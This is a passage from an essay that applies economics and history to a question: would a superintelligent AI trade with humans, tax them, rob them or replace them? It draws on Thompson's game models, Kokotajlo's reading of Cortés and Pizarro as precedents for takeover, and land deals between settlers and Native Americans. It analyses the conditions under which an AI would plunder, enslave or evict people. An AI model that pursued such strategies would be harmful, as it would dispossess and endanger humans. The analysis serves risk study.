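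Albrecht also presents a strong objection from the economist Philip Trammell, that AI will keep inventing new products, which can draw spending away from human work even if people like human work as much as ever. The original Coca-Cola once had half the American soda market, but its share fell below 20 percent as companies introduced more drinks. The 4.5 percent is a minimum only if the 15 percent is too, and an experiment on today's buyers can't show that.

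Albrecht's argument also depends on people controlling the spending. If a superintelligence owned nearly everything and wanted only paperclips, it would have no reason to pay extra for a human therapist.

### Why we don't trade with ants

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with us often point out that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, agrees that we don't, but thinks most people wrongly explain this by assuming that ants have nothing we want, or that we could take it if they did. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase other insects off crops, look for leaks inside walls or stay out of our kitchens. We can't get most of these things by force, which only lets us kill the ants and take their dirt.

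Ants would also clean for a reasonable price. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar, and Grace allows $5 a day to tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip a small carcass in a few weeks, which she estimates at about 70 grams a day. She guesses that the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh about 50 grams, so the colony could clean it for $5 a day, compared with about $35 an hour for a human cleaner.

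We don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay. They may also lack the memory to keep a promise they made five minutes ago. A superintelligence could talk to us, so Grace thinks the comparison with ants fails. Even if we couldn't follow most of its thoughts, we would understand an offer to leave us alone if we moved out of the way.

She is right about ants, but communication may not be enough for trade. People can communicate with dogs well enough to teach them complicated jobs, and dogs understand rewards. Yet a sheepdog that saves a farmer thousands of dollars in wages gets only food and somewhere to sleep. We own dogs, breed them to want what suits us, and kill the dangerous ones. People can understand contracts and dogs can't, but that understanding is of little use to people who can't refuse the terms.

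Grace also concedes that at some point people will probably be less useful to AI than ants could be to us. Ants are small enough to do jobs that we can't, whereas AI may eventually be able to do every job that we can. She expects us to remain useful for some niche tasks for a while, because AI might become very powerful before it reaches that point.

### Trade compared with robbery

The theorem of comparative advantage compares trading with being left alone. In David Ricardo's original example, England needs 220 hours of work to make one unit each of cloth and wine, and Portugal needs 170. If England makes only cloth and Portugal makes only wine, and they swap one unit of cloth for one of wine, each ends up with the same goods, but England needs only 200 hours and Portugal 160. Neither country can lose by trading, because either could refuse and go back to making both goods.

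*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* illustrates the importance of that right to refuse with a dictator of England who conquers Portugal and orders everyone there to make wine. He still wants each country to do the work at which it has a comparative advantage, so total production may be the same as under free trade. But he decides how much the Portuguese get, and their alternative to working for him is death instead of self-sufficiency. Horses were always in this position, so according to the post, their fate doesn't contradict the theorem, which never applied to them.

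Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, made a similar point in 2024 in response to some people's claim that a superintelligence would leave us alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives only about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so to someone who owned all of it, our share would be worth about what $77 is worth to a man with $170 billion. But such a man doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it. He would pay $77 for something only if he wanted it and couldn't get it for less elsewhere.

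Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that we would have anything a superintelligence would want to buy. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the theorem doesn't imply people could use $77 of sunlight to make more of what a superintelligence values than it could make from the same sunlight itself. The post adds that even if we could, the superintelligence might force us to do the work instead of trading with us.

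Yudkowsky's comparison answers the argument from size, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would care nothing for us. Rich people give money to causes they care about. Even feeding ten billion people on meat would take only a few trillionths of the Sun's output, so a very slight concern for us might be enough. But this would be a gift rather than a trade, so we can't use comparative advantage to predict it.

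### Thompson's four games

Even if the strong can rob the weak, an economist can ask whether they would gain by doing so. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) examines this question through four games, most of which put people in a worse position than the game before. The AI in these games gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that people own.

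In the first game, people can still punish the AI, for example by fining it or capping its electricity. The AI chooses whether to trade or steal, and if it steals, people choose whether to punish it. The symbols below are Thompson's, and the numbers are invented.

| What happens | AI's payoff | Humans' payoff |
|---|---|---|
| AI trades | $E_a = 1$ | $E_h = 4$ |
| AI steals, humans do nothing | $S_a = 10$ | $-H_h = -8$ |
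| AI steals, humans punish it | $-P_a = -5$ | $-C_h = -3$ |

To solve the game, start with the last move. After a theft, people lose 8 if they do nothing and 3 if they punish the AI and take the zinc back, so they punish it. The AI can predict this, so it compares 1 from trading with −5 from stealing, and it trades. If punishment cost people 12 instead of 3, they would let the theft go, and the AI would steal and get 10. So the AI trades only if punishing it would cost people less than putting up with the theft. (Thompson notes that people might sensibly tolerate small thefts, as societies tolerate some crime.)

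In the second game the AI is too strong to punish, but there are others like it nearby, and people can move their zinc production to a rival's territory. The game now repeats forever. The AI can take everything, which brings in $S_a$ once and only $s_a$ a year after people leave, or it can skim a smaller amount, $T_a$, every year. A payoff one year away is worth $\delta$ times as much to it as the same payoff now, where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1 and is higher for a more patient AI. Skimming is at least as good when

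$$\frac{T_a}{1-\delta} \geq S_a + \frac{\delta s_a}{1-\delta}$$

which simplifies to

$$\delta(S_a - s_a) \geq S_a - T_a$$

If $S_a$ is 10, $T_a$ is 7 and $s_a$ is 2, the AI skims when $\delta$ is at least 0.375, so it needn't be very patient. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". The market works only if the rival would take less than the local AI takes when it steals, which Thompson assumes. The AIs could also avoid the competition by colluding.

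In the third game, one AI rules everyone, people cannot leave, and the AI decides whether to trade, steal or tax. Thompson borrows the idea of an encompassing interest from the economist Mancur Olson's work on why some rulers take only part of what their subjects make. If the AI takes everything, people have little reason to mine zinc next year, so it loses future income. The same inequality as before determines whether the AI taxes or steals, but income now falls because people stop producing rather than because they leave. The AI might bind itself to a fixed tax rate if that persuaded people to invest more.

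Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can back itself up and most of its life lies in the future. He therefore warns that giving an AI only short-term goals as a safety measure might make it more inclined to plunder.

But a long life doesn't guarantee patience in this sense. An AI that can invest what it takes will compare next year's tax with what this year's loot would grow into by then. At a return of 4 percent, a unit of zinc next year is worth 0.96 of a unit now, so $\delta$ is 0.96, far above the threshold of 0.375. In Hanson's economy, where investments grow about four-thousandfold in a year, $\delta$ is about 0.0002, and even an immortal ruler would take everything at once.

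The last game is about an AI that has only one chance to deal with people, so it has no future taxes to protect. Here Thompson adapts Leeson's account of how traders dealt with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People move first. If they produce a lot of zinc, the AI will steal it, so they produce only enough for themselves. The AI then has to choose between stealing the little there is, ignoring people, and paying in advance for zinc they haven't yet mined. If trade is worth $E_a$ to it, ignoring people is worth $I_a$, and it values the later delivery at a fraction $\beta$ of its worth today, it pays in advance when

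$$\beta \geq \frac{I_a}{E_a}$$

If trade is worth 6 and ignoring people is worth 3, $\beta$ must be at least one half. People keep their side of the bargain because the AI would otherwise take what they have left.

In this game, stealing from people who have cut their output is worse for the AI than trading with them, or even than ignoring them, whereas in the two earlier games it is better than trading. If it were still better here, the AI would take what little they produced and give nothing in return. Thompson argues that robbing people who own almost nothing isn't worth the computing it takes, which seems reasonable if their subsistence output really is that small.

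The game also gives the AI no chance to take its payment back. People can eat food before the AI reclaims it, but a payment in land or shares would be only as safe as the zinc. The game also assumes that people can refuse to work. Thompson discusses slavery under the third game, arguing that a patient owner would feed, educate and look after its slaves if that raised their output over time. This gives an owner a reason to avoid pointless cruelty, but it guarantees slaves nothing beyond what makes them productive.

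Thompson concludes that the AI will take everything only if people can't impose credible sanctions, they have no way to leave, and the AI is impatient.

### Is human output worth more than the land?

All this assumes that human output is worth having. In a footnote, Thompson defends the assumption with comparative advantage. Even if the AI is better at making zinc, its processing power may have more valuable uses, such as interstellar engineering, so the AI would gain more by leaving the zinc to people.

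This argument is unconvincing because people use resources that the AI wants. Suppose Adam needs 3 of the 8 carrots he grows each season to stay alive, so a ruler can tax him at most 5. If the ruler evicts him and puts a copy of Betty on his plot, it gets 10 carrots and uses 1 to run the copy, which leaves 9. The ruler's encompassing interest in the plot therefore gives it a reason to replace Adam.

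Thompson's games don't include this option. We can add it by letting $R$ be what the AI would get each season from people's land and energy if it used them itself, and $K$ the one-time cost of removing the people. The AI does better by replacing them than by taxing them when

$$\frac{R - T_a}{1-\delta} > K$$

If $R$ is less than $T_a$, the AI never gains from replacing anyone, and Thompson's conclusion stands. If $R$ is greater, a more patient AI gains more from replacing people. With Adam's numbers, $R - T_a$ is 4. Suppose evicting him costs 30 carrots. At a $\delta$ of 0.8, the gain from eviction is worth 20 carrots, so the AI lets him stay. At 0.9, the gain is worth 40, so the AI evicts him. A patient AI can therefore also bring about the worst outcome, so Thompson's third condition is no longer necessary.

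How $R$ compares with $T_a$ for real people depends partly on energy, and we can make a very rough estimate for the present. Growing one person's food as crops takes about 10 kilowatts of sunlight. Solar panels on the same land would produce about 2 kilowatts of electricity. The world's energy use per person adds another 2 kilowatts or so. Four kilowatts would run about four current AI chips, which together can do something like $10^{16}$ operations a second. That matches the lowest of Restrepo's estimates for a brain and is a hundredth of the highest.

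On this crude measure, a person may still be a better use of the energy than the chips. People also have hands and already exist, while the chips have to be manufactured. But people sleep for a third of the day, and an AI may need far fewer operations than a brain to do the same job, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic. Chips also keep getting more efficient, unlike brains. So human output may well be worth the resources today, but it seems unsafe to assume that it would be for a civilisation with far better technology than ours.

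Much therefore depends on $K$. People can fight back, or hide or destroy what the AI wants, and a war might damage things the AI values more than farmland. The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney used costs of this kind to explain when settlers in North America bought land from Native Americans and when they took it. A larger gap in technology would presumably make it cheaper to remove people. It might also make coexistence cheaper, for instance by letting people live well on much less land, and we can't tell from theory which cost would fall faster.

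Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people and harms them only as a side effect, as a factory might poison a river. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and says that the greater the harm, the greater their incentive to find a way to pay. But that incentive doesn't ensure that they have the means to pay. If the AI has no use for their work, they can offer only what they own, and an AI strong enough to ignore their laws could take that.

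## What happened when technologically unequal societies met

Native Americans in the early United States were in much the same position. Settlers had little use for their labor but badly wanted their land, and in the long run had the numbers and weapons to take it. Even so, for decades they mostly bought it. In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) asked why buying came first and fighting later replaced it.

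### Buying and taking land in North America

European settlers arrived with royal charters that granted them land where tribes already lived. *Raid or Trade?*, Truth on the Market's summary of Anderson and McChesney's article, explains that each side first had to decide whether to press its claim or drop it. If both pressed, they could bargain or fight. Anderson and McChesney analysed this choice with tools economists had developed for legal disputes, where the two sides can settle or go to trial.

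In a simple model of this kind, with invented numbers, a piece of land is worth 100 both to the settlers and to the tribe that lives on it. The settlers think they have a 90 percent chance of winning a fight, the tribe puts its own chance at 40 percent, and a fight would cost each side 20. The settlers expect 90 − 20 = 70 from fighting, so they would rather buy the land at any price below 30. The tribe expects 40 − 20 = 20, so it would rather sell at any price above 20, and the two sides might agree on 25.

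Now suppose an army does the fighting and taxpayers elsewhere pay for it. The war costs as much as before, but the settlers bear only 2 of the 20. They expect to gain 88 from a fight, so they will pay at most 12 for the land. The tribe still wants at least 20, so there is a war.

In general, the two sides fight when

$$(p_s + p_t - 1)V > c_s + c_t$$

where $p_s$ and $p_t$ are the settlers' and the tribe's estimates of their own chances, $V$ is the value of the land, and $c_s$ and $c_t$ are the costs of fighting. If they agree about the odds, $p_s$ and $p_t$ add up to 1, the left side is zero, and bargaining is always better for both. This is true however unequal they are. A tribe that knows it is weak gets a low price but avoids a war.

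The historical record roughly follows the pattern. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* quotes a summary by the journalist John Tierney, who says that treaties with tribes far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. After the Civil War the number of battles soared, and Congress ended treaty-making in 1871. Wooster's *Military-Indian Conflict* reports that by the end of the century the army had fought more than 1,500 battles and skirmishes with Native Americans. The army acknowledged losing over 4,000 regular soldiers killed, wounded or missing, or about three per fight.

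Anderson and McChesney think the standing army was a major cause of the change. Settlers who relied on a militia had to leave their farms and risk their own lives. A professional army spared them this, and its officers needed wars to win promotion. The timing is less clear than the argument requires. Tierney dates the standing army to the Mexican War of the 1840s, while the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, a strongly anti-government article that relies on the same research, dates it to 1865. Much of the worst fighting happened between 1865 and 1890, when, according to *The Indian Wars and US*, Congress often tried to limit the army's size.

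A simpler explanation is that land west of the Mississippi became more valuable to settlers just as the tribes ran out of places to go. The government had been buying the tribes' land and moving them there, expecting few settlers to follow. According to HistoryNet, this began to change in the late 1840s, when fertile land and gold drew tens of thousands of people across the river. Since this happened at about the same time as the Mexican War, we can't use the number of battles per decade to measure how much the army mattered.

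A two-sided model also leaves out other tribes. *The Expansion of the Western Sioux* (White, 1978) points out that for most peoples of the northern and central plains, the white invasion was not necessarily the crucial one. The Crow, for example, sided with the army against the Sioux.

### How voluntary were the treaties?

In the counts of treaties and battles, every treaty is a trade. But Carlos, Feir and Redish (2021), in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the US Economy*, argue that treaties ranged from free exchange to outright theft, with no sharp line between voluntary and involuntary ones. For instance, the counts would include the 1835 Cherokee treaty only as a treaty, although a small group of Cherokees had signed away the nation's land in the Southeast and the Cherokee government rejected the agreement. The Senate ratified it anyway, and soldiers later forced out about 16,000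 people, of whom perhaps 4,000 died.

The price could also be very low. In 1851 the Santee Sioux sold 24 million acres in Minnesota for $1,410,000, or about 6 cents an acre, when the federal government's minimum price for public land was $1.25 an acre. The Independent Institute calls this a typical trade. The government then failed to pay what it had promised. After a crop failure in 1862 the Santee tried to take the land back, and the army hanged 38 of them.

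The main thing missing from the simple model is whether the buyer keeps its promises after the sale. In the model, the tribe sells for 25 and the deal is complete, but a tribe that accepted yearly payments needed the buyer to remain honest after the land was gone. Carlos and colleagues describe how Congress, the courts, presidents and the army changed the rules in settlers' favour as the balance of power shifted. They also find that the more people settled in neighbouring counties, the faster the land changed hands. Costs explain much of this history, including why settlers bargained at first, but the later bargains protected the tribes very little.

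The tribes knew that land was valuable. They farmed it, managed it with fire and fought each other over it. But they could not have predicted from their own economies how many people would come. Nor was it obvious that selling land would mean losing the power to make laws there. Carlos and colleagues note that when a Canadian buys a house in the United States, the house stays under American law. One sale to a settler might have little effect on who governed, but many sales could leave a tribe unable to enforce its own laws.

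### Mexico, Peru and the Indian Ocean

The Spanish conquered the two largest empires in the Americas quickly and with few people. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses these conquests and a Portuguese campaign in Asia to argue that a small force can sometimes take over a large region without an overwhelming lead in technology. Kokotajlo wanted to know whether an AI could do the same, but he warns that he is not a historian and that three cases prove nothing about AI.

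| Campaign | Europeans | Local allies | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés in Mexico, 1519–21 | About 500 on landing, 1,000 at the final assault | 6,000 in late 1519, 75,000 to 200,000 at the final assault | 80,000 to 300,000 at the final assault |
| Francisco Pizarro in Peru, 1532–33 | 168 on arrival | None at first, some Inca factions later | About 40,000 near the first battle |
| Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean, 1506–15 | Usually about 1,000 | Rulers with local quarrels | Several states, some with more cannon |

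Cortés landed without his governor's permission. According to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, a history textbook chapter, he soon learned that the Aztecs' neighbours resented paying them tribute and losing captives to them for labour and sacrifice. He allied with one of these neighbours, Tlaxcala, marched into the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, and took the emperor Moctezuma hostage. When a larger Spanish force came to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. The Aztecs drove him out in 1520, inflicting heavy losses. He returned the next year with a much larger allied army and took the city.

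Pizarro reached Peru just after Atahualpa won a five-year civil war. Atahualpa invited the Spaniards to a meeting, planning to seize their horses and most able men and kill the rest, but the Spaniards ambushed him first. They collected an enormous ransom in gold, executed him anyway and took the capital, Cuzco, in 1533, though they were still putting down resistance in 1572.

Afonso de Albuquerque set out to control the Indian Ocean's trade a few years after the Portuguese first sailed there around Africa. He aimed to hold the ports that ships had to pass rather than build an empire, and he captured Goa and Malacca though his opponents usually outnumbered his forces.

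Kokotajlo thinks technology explains only part of these conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. He guesses that the rest was strategic and diplomatic skill gained from experience. Pizarro could copy what Cortés had done, and the Portuguese had spent about a century taking ports and building forts around Africa. Moctezuma and Atahualpa had never met anyone like the Spanish, and both misjudged them badly. This fits the bargaining model, in which people fight when they are wrong about the odds. Atahualpa had about 240 soldiers for every Spaniard and presumably thought there was nothing to bargain over.

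He calls the technological lead modest. That seems right for the Indian Ocean, although Portuguese ships were better armed than anything they met there. The claim is harder to defend for the Americas. Armies in Europe and Asia had used iron weapons for more than two thousand years and had fought on horseback for nearly as long, but nobody in Mexico or Peru had done either.

The losing side might have predicted some of this from its own economy. The Aztecs understood tribute, so Moctezuma might reasonably have expected a strong visitor to demand it. The demand for gold was harder to foresee. The Incas made gold into ornaments and sacred objects but did not use it as money, whereas in Spain it could buy an army or pay off a debt. An Inca official who valued gold by its uses at home would have badly underestimated what Pizarro's men would risk for it.

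### Disease, allies and the choice of cases

Many people think disease, rather than weapons or cunning, decided the outcome of the European conquest of the Americas. *Scientists weigh in on Stephen Hawking's alien warning* (Khan, 2010) quotes the physicist B.G. Sidharth making this argument, and readers of Kokotajlo's post raised the same objection.

In Mexico the order of events counts against the strongest version of this view. Smallpox seems to have arrived in 1520 with the force that came to arrest Cortés, after he had won over Tlaxcala and captured the emperor. The disease also killed his allies, but Macmillan says that it devastated the besieged city and greatly helped the Spanish win. In Peru an epidemic, possibly of smallpox, arrived before Pizarro. It is widely believed to have killed the previous emperor and his heir, which would make it a cause of the civil war that Pizarro exploited.

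Kokotajlo replies that disease did not help Afonso. That is true, but Afonso held ports and did not try to rule the millions of people inland. Europeans also failed to conquer most of the African interior, where disease mostly killed Europeans, until the late nineteenth century. So disease may have mattered less for winning the first battles than for ruling afterwards, since later epidemics left the conquered peoples too few to drive the Spanish out. Scholars still dispute how many died. Carlos and colleagues cite recent researchers who think earlier scholars overestimated the effect of European diseases in North America.

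On Macmillan's figures, about one soldier in 76 at the final assault on Tenochtitlan was Spanish, and the rest were local allies. This could be described as a small force conquering an empire, or as a revolt by the empire's subjects and enemies in which the smallest partner ended up ruling. Kokotajlo accepts that the allies were crucial and regards winning them over as part of the method of conquest. The alliance made good sense for Tlaxcala given what anyone there could know in 1519. The Aztecs were a constant threat, while a few hundred foreigners far from home looked easy to manage. The Tlaxcalans could not have known how many more would follow, or that most of their own descendants would die of foreign diseases.

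Kokotajlo also argues that he did not pick two successes from a long list of failures, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. He guessed that a third case must exist before he had heard of Afonso, and found him the same morning. But he was looking for successful conquerors, and a search like that leaves out the failures. Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the force that Cortés defeated, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four reached Mexico. The Mapuche in Chile kept most of their land for three centuries. A Chinese fleet drove off the Portuguese in 1521. Afonso also achieved less than Kokotajlo credits him with. Kokotajlo says Afonso's plan was complete by 1513, but that year Afonso failed to take Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, and spices kept reaching Europe by that route.

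The difficulty of conquest helps to explain which societies fell. Macmillan notes that the well-organised Aztec and Inca empires were easier to take over than the Maya, who lived in many small states and held out in places until the end of the seventeenth century. Whoever captured the Inca emperor gained a working system of roads, officials and labour service. An invader in Maya country had to fight for one town after another and found little gold in any of them. Afonso likewise needed only a few harbours to tax a great deal of trade. But this difficulty was not visible in advance. The administration that made the Inca empire strong against its neighbours also made it vulnerable to Pizarro, and its rulers could not have learned this from its past.

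### Villages that traded with stronger raiders

In west central Africa, some weak communities found a way to trade with people who could have robbed them. Leeson (2007) studied this in *Trading with Bandits*, using the reports of about twenty European travellers from the later nineteenth century.

Caravans of traders walked inland from the coast of what is now Angola to buy ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. A typical caravan had 70 or 80 people and carried cloth, tobacco, gin and guns. The villages had no other source of guns, so the traders could decide how well armed the villagers were. The traders could also rob a village and escape to the coast, while the villagers stayed near the forests they worked in.

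Like the people in Thompson's last game, the villagers protected themselves by having little to steal. They left the rubber in the vines and the wax in the hives until someone paid in advance, then took months or years to deliver. They asked for payment in goods such as alcohol and tobacco, which they could use up before the trader came back. Once a village owed a trader goods, he also had a reason to protect it from other caravans. Leeson reports that by the end of the century, Angola was exporting close to $4 million worth of goods a year from the remote interior.

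Villages that kept livestock or slaves could not hide their wealth so easily, and they charged visiting traders tribute. Suppose a caravan can rob a village now and gain 60, or trade and receive goods worth 100 later. A patient caravan that values the later delivery at 90 will trade, and will pay up to 30 for permission. A caravan that values it at only 50 will rob the village. If three caravans in four are patient and a robbery costs the village 60, a tribute of 20 from each patient caravan covers the loss.

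The best evidence for Leeson's explanation is that travellers rarely mention such credit in the first half of the century, when slaves were the main export, but often mention it in the second half, after Portugal had banned the slave trade from Angola and traders had turned to ivory, rubber and wax. Credit did little to protect people from traders who wanted slaves, because villagers could delay harvesting goods until somebody paid, but they themselves were already there to be seized.

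This also helps explain why Native Americans were in a worse position. Land exists whether or not anyone works, so the Santee could not withhold it by refusing to work, as a village could withhold rubber. The same was true of the gold in Peru, which was already lying in temples and palaces.

However, the trade was not entirely peaceful. Leeson notes that when one chief could not repay a trader, the trader took ten men and ten goats. The protection also depended on the stronger side being unable to stay and force people to work. In the neighbouring Congo Free State, from the 1890s, the agents of King Leopold of Belgium also wanted wild rubber. They had a permanent army and took women hostage until the men brought in their quota, so leaving rubber ungathered no longer kept it from them.

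The villagers seem to have understood the traders' motives very well, since their defence depended on predicting what a trader would do if he found a full storehouse. They had dealt with such people for generations. But they could not have worked out at home why the price of rubber kept rising. It rose because people in Europe and America were buying bicycles, and later cars, with rubber tyres.

### Japan after 1853

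Commodore Matthew Perry arrived near Edo (now Tokyo) in July 1853 with four warships, two of them powered by steam. Japan had almost no way to stop them. Perry wanted coal for American steamships on the way to China, help for shipwrecked sailors and eventually trade. He returned with a larger fleet in 1854 and got a treaty that opened two ports. Under further treaties in 1858, Japan gave up control of its tariffs and the power to try foreigners in its courts.

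Before Perry arrived, news from abroad was a better guide for Japanese officials than economic reasoning from conditions at home. Japan had no steamships, so nobody could have predicted the demand for coal by studying its economy. But the officials knew roughly what to expect, because Dutch merchants in Nagasaki had told them about Britain's recent war with China and warned them that Perry was coming.

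Prices inside Japan were misleading too. Gold there was worth about five times its weight in silver, compared with about fifteen times in the rest of the world. After the ports opened to trade in 1859, a foreigner could exchange silver for Japanese gold, sell the gold in China and come back with three times as much silver. The government had to change its coinage within about a year. Economists would have predicted this, but only if they knew the foreign price.

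The stronger countries settled for trade with Japan partly because conquering some thirty million people with a large warrior class would have been expensive, and treaties gave them most of what they wanted. They were also wary of each other, and several were soon busy with wars elsewhere. These reasons seem incomplete, because India had far more people and Britain conquered it anyway, largely with Indian soldiers and Indian taxes. Japan was less divided than India, and by the time Perry arrived, its leaders could learn from what had happened in India and China.

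Japan learned quickly. A new government took power in 1868, abolished the privileges of the samurai, sent half its leading members abroad to study and hired foreign engineers. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, and regained full control of its tariffs in 1911. It also sent warships to Korea, imposed a treaty in 1876 much like those it had signed under pressure, and annexed the country in 1910.

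Costs can explain why Japan wanted to modernise, but they don't explain very well why it succeeded when China, which faced similar threats and started a little earlier, did not. The case at least shows that a weaker party may not stay weak. Anyone who assumed in 1853 that the gap would last, or that only the stronger side would change, would have been wrong within a lifetime.

### Hawking's comparison with Columbus

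The physicist Stephen Hawking applied this kind of history to a much larger technological gap. In a 2010 television series, he said that if aliens visited us, the outcome would be much like Columbus's landing in America, which "didn't turn out very well for the Native Americans." He imagined the aliens as nomads in enormous ships who had used up their own planet and wanted others.

The usual reply is that Earth is a poor place to get raw materials. Literary Hub's *Why Would Aliens Even Bother with Earth?*, by the astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell, points out that Jupiter's moon Europa has more liquid water than Earth does. Most of Earth's iron, nickel and gold sank into its core while the planet was molten, but some asteroids are almost pure metal. StarDate's *Invaders* (2018) adds that lifting anything away from Earth's gravity takes a lot of energy. A kilogram needs about 63 megajoules to escape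 from Earth, nearly 500 times what it needs to escape from Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt.

Dartnell similarly argues that anyone who can build a starship wouldn't need slaves, because they could build robots, which don't need food and are easier to repair. He says minerals may be an exception, because the slow movement of Earth's crust concentrates some metals into rich ores, and planets where this happens may be rare.

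This simple economic argument rules out aliens who cross the galaxy just for water, but it doesn't show that visitors would leave Earth's materials alone. Travelling at a tenth of the speed of light takes about 450 million megajoules per kilogram of ship. Visitors who had used that much energy might not care about the further 63 megajoules per kilogram needed to lift material off Earth. They would care if they wanted to mine on a huge scale, but then they would only take the asteroids first. Armstrong and Sandberg describe engineers who would dismantle Mercury for its materials despite its gravity. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) describes a civilisation that expands as fast as it sustainably can, and that would probably use up Earth as well and destroy us if we got in its way.

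In *Alien Invasion*, the physicist Paul Davies gives a different reason for calm. He argues that there were stars and planets long before Earth formed, so if aliens are common and some of them want planets like ours, one group should have noticed Earth millions of years ago and could have taken it before humans existed. This is a good argument against a galaxy full of nomadic civilisations, but it doesn't apply to a civilisation that has only recently begun to travel. Bunn, in *I for one welcome our new alien overlords*, adds that hiding would be pointless, since anyone able to reach us could first find Earth with a telescope.

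A more basic weakness of the shopping argument is that it assumes we know what the more advanced society wants. Columbus, who met the Taíno in the Caribbean in 1492, wanted gold, a route to Asia and converts to Christianity, and in 1495 he shipped about 500 Taíno to Spain to sell as slaves. The Taíno could have reasoned that people with such ships must come from a country with plenty of timber, water, food and labour, and so had no reason to cross an ocean for more. They would have been right about the timber and water but wrong about the labour, and this reasoning would not have revealed Columbus's other aims.

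Baum and colleagues list several motives aliens might have that have nothing to do with cheap materials, such as spreading a religion, removing a possible rival or keeping us for entertainment. They repeat the biologist J.B.S. Haldane's remark that people keep sea lions in captivity partly because they can balance a ball on their noses, a talent the sea lions have no reason to think valuable. Even aliens who cared equally about everyone might destroy us if they valued the number of lives and could support more lives with the same resources.

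The reply to Hawking corrects one story about aliens, but we learn little from it about other such stories. As Davies complains, Hawking's comparison has no firmer basis, because it attributes the motives of one group of Europeans in 1492 to beings nobody has met.

### One species, small gaps and shared needs

Everyone in these cases was human. Cortés acquired interpreters within weeks of landing, which made his alliances possible. The weaker side could learn as well. Plains tribes became expert riders after the Spanish brought horses to America, and Japanese engineers studied the same textbooks as British ones. This learning took time and access, but not better brains. A weaker party that could not understand the stronger one's methods could not escape its position by learning them, as Japan did.

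The differences in technology were also small compared with the ones futurists discuss. Americans in 1853 were perhaps two or three times as rich as the Japanese, and American incomes took decades to double. Japan had about fifty years to catch up with countries whose economies grew slowly. In Hanson's economy, which doubles every month, anyone left out would fall behind by a factor of three in about seven weeks.

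Shared needs made the stronger side easier to predict but not always safer to deal with. Settlers and tribes understood why the other wanted land, since both needed it to grow or hunt food, but this also meant they could not both have it. The African villages did better with traders who wanted things the villagers barely used. A visitor that did not need food might have no use for farmland, or might want to cover it with solar panels.

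## Whether new kinds of agents would have economic motives

The villagers in Angola could predict what a passing trader would do because they knew he wanted to make money. It is much harder to guess what a mind that never gets hungry, raises children or grows old would want. It would still face scarcity, and so opportunity costs, but Robbins insisted that nobody's motives can be derived from economic theory. Scholars also disagree about whether all humans have the same motives.

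### Polanyi and his critics

The economic historian Karl Polanyi argued in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that the desire to profit from exchange played no important part in human economies before the market societies of the nineteenth century. People had always traded, but custom, kinship and religion mostly decided who got what. One of his main examples was the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, where a man grew yams for his sister's household and earned a good reputation in return. Polanyi's followers call such economies "embedded" in social life. If he was right, anyone who expects the profit motive to govern the distant future is extrapolating from only about two centuries of history.

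Many economists and anthropologists replied that people everywhere have to make choices under scarcity. A Trobriand gardener with one plot and one season has to decide how many yams to give his sister and his chief, and how much time to leave for fishing. The anthropologist Scott Cook attributed the opposite view to an "obsolete 'anti-market' mentality" in the title of a 1966 article.

Much of this dispute is about words, because Polanyi's claim was mainly about motives and institutions while his critics' was about choice. The same behaviour can often support both claims. The sociologist Max Weber described a farm worker who mowed two and a half acres a day at one mark an acre. When his employer raised the rate to 1.25 marks to get more hay mown, the man mowed only two acres a day, which earned him the two and a half marks he was used to. A critic of Polanyi would say that the man preferred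 free time to extra money, and Polanyi would say that the man wasn't out for gain.

Old prices are better evidence, since a rate fixed by custom should not rise and fall with supply. Polanyi was wrong to believe that the merchants of Assur, who traded in Anatolia about 3,900 years ago, worked at fixed rates and ran no risk from the market. Scholars have since read thousands of the merchants' letters, which survive on clay tablets. The letters show that the merchants sold tin for roughly twice what it had cost them at home, complained about bad prices and discussed when to hold back stock.

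The Trobriand evidence is more mixed. Bronislaw Malinowski, the anthropologist Polanyi relied on, reported that the islanders also haggled over ordinary goods, and that they looked down on anyone who haggled in a ceremonial exchange. So they knew how to seek a bargain, and custom determined when it was acceptable.

In 2001 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues published results from the ultimatum game, played in 15 small societies of foragers, herders and farmers. One player proposed how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refused, neither got anything. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer, so a proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing. Average offers ranged from 26 percent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 percent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Societies that bought and sold more tended to make more generous offers,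 which neither side of the older dispute would have predicted.

The ability to seek gain therefore seems to be old and widespread among humans, but how much of life it governs varies a lot. This is weak evidence that machines, which do not share our ancestry, would have it too.

### Random shoppers, rats and random traders

Some economic patterns appear even when nobody has economic motives. In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), Becker showed that people who choose at random will still, on average, buy less of something when its price rises, because their budgets force them to.

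Suppose each shopper has $100 to spend on meat at $10 a kilogram and bread at $5 a loaf, and divides the money at random. On average they spend half on each and buy 5 kilograms and 10 loaves. If the price of meat doubles, the average falls to 2.5 kilograms. Part of this fall happens because the shoppers are now poorer, so suppose we raise each budget to $150, enough to buy the old average basket at the new prices. On average they still buy only 3.75 kilograms of meat, and 15 loaves.

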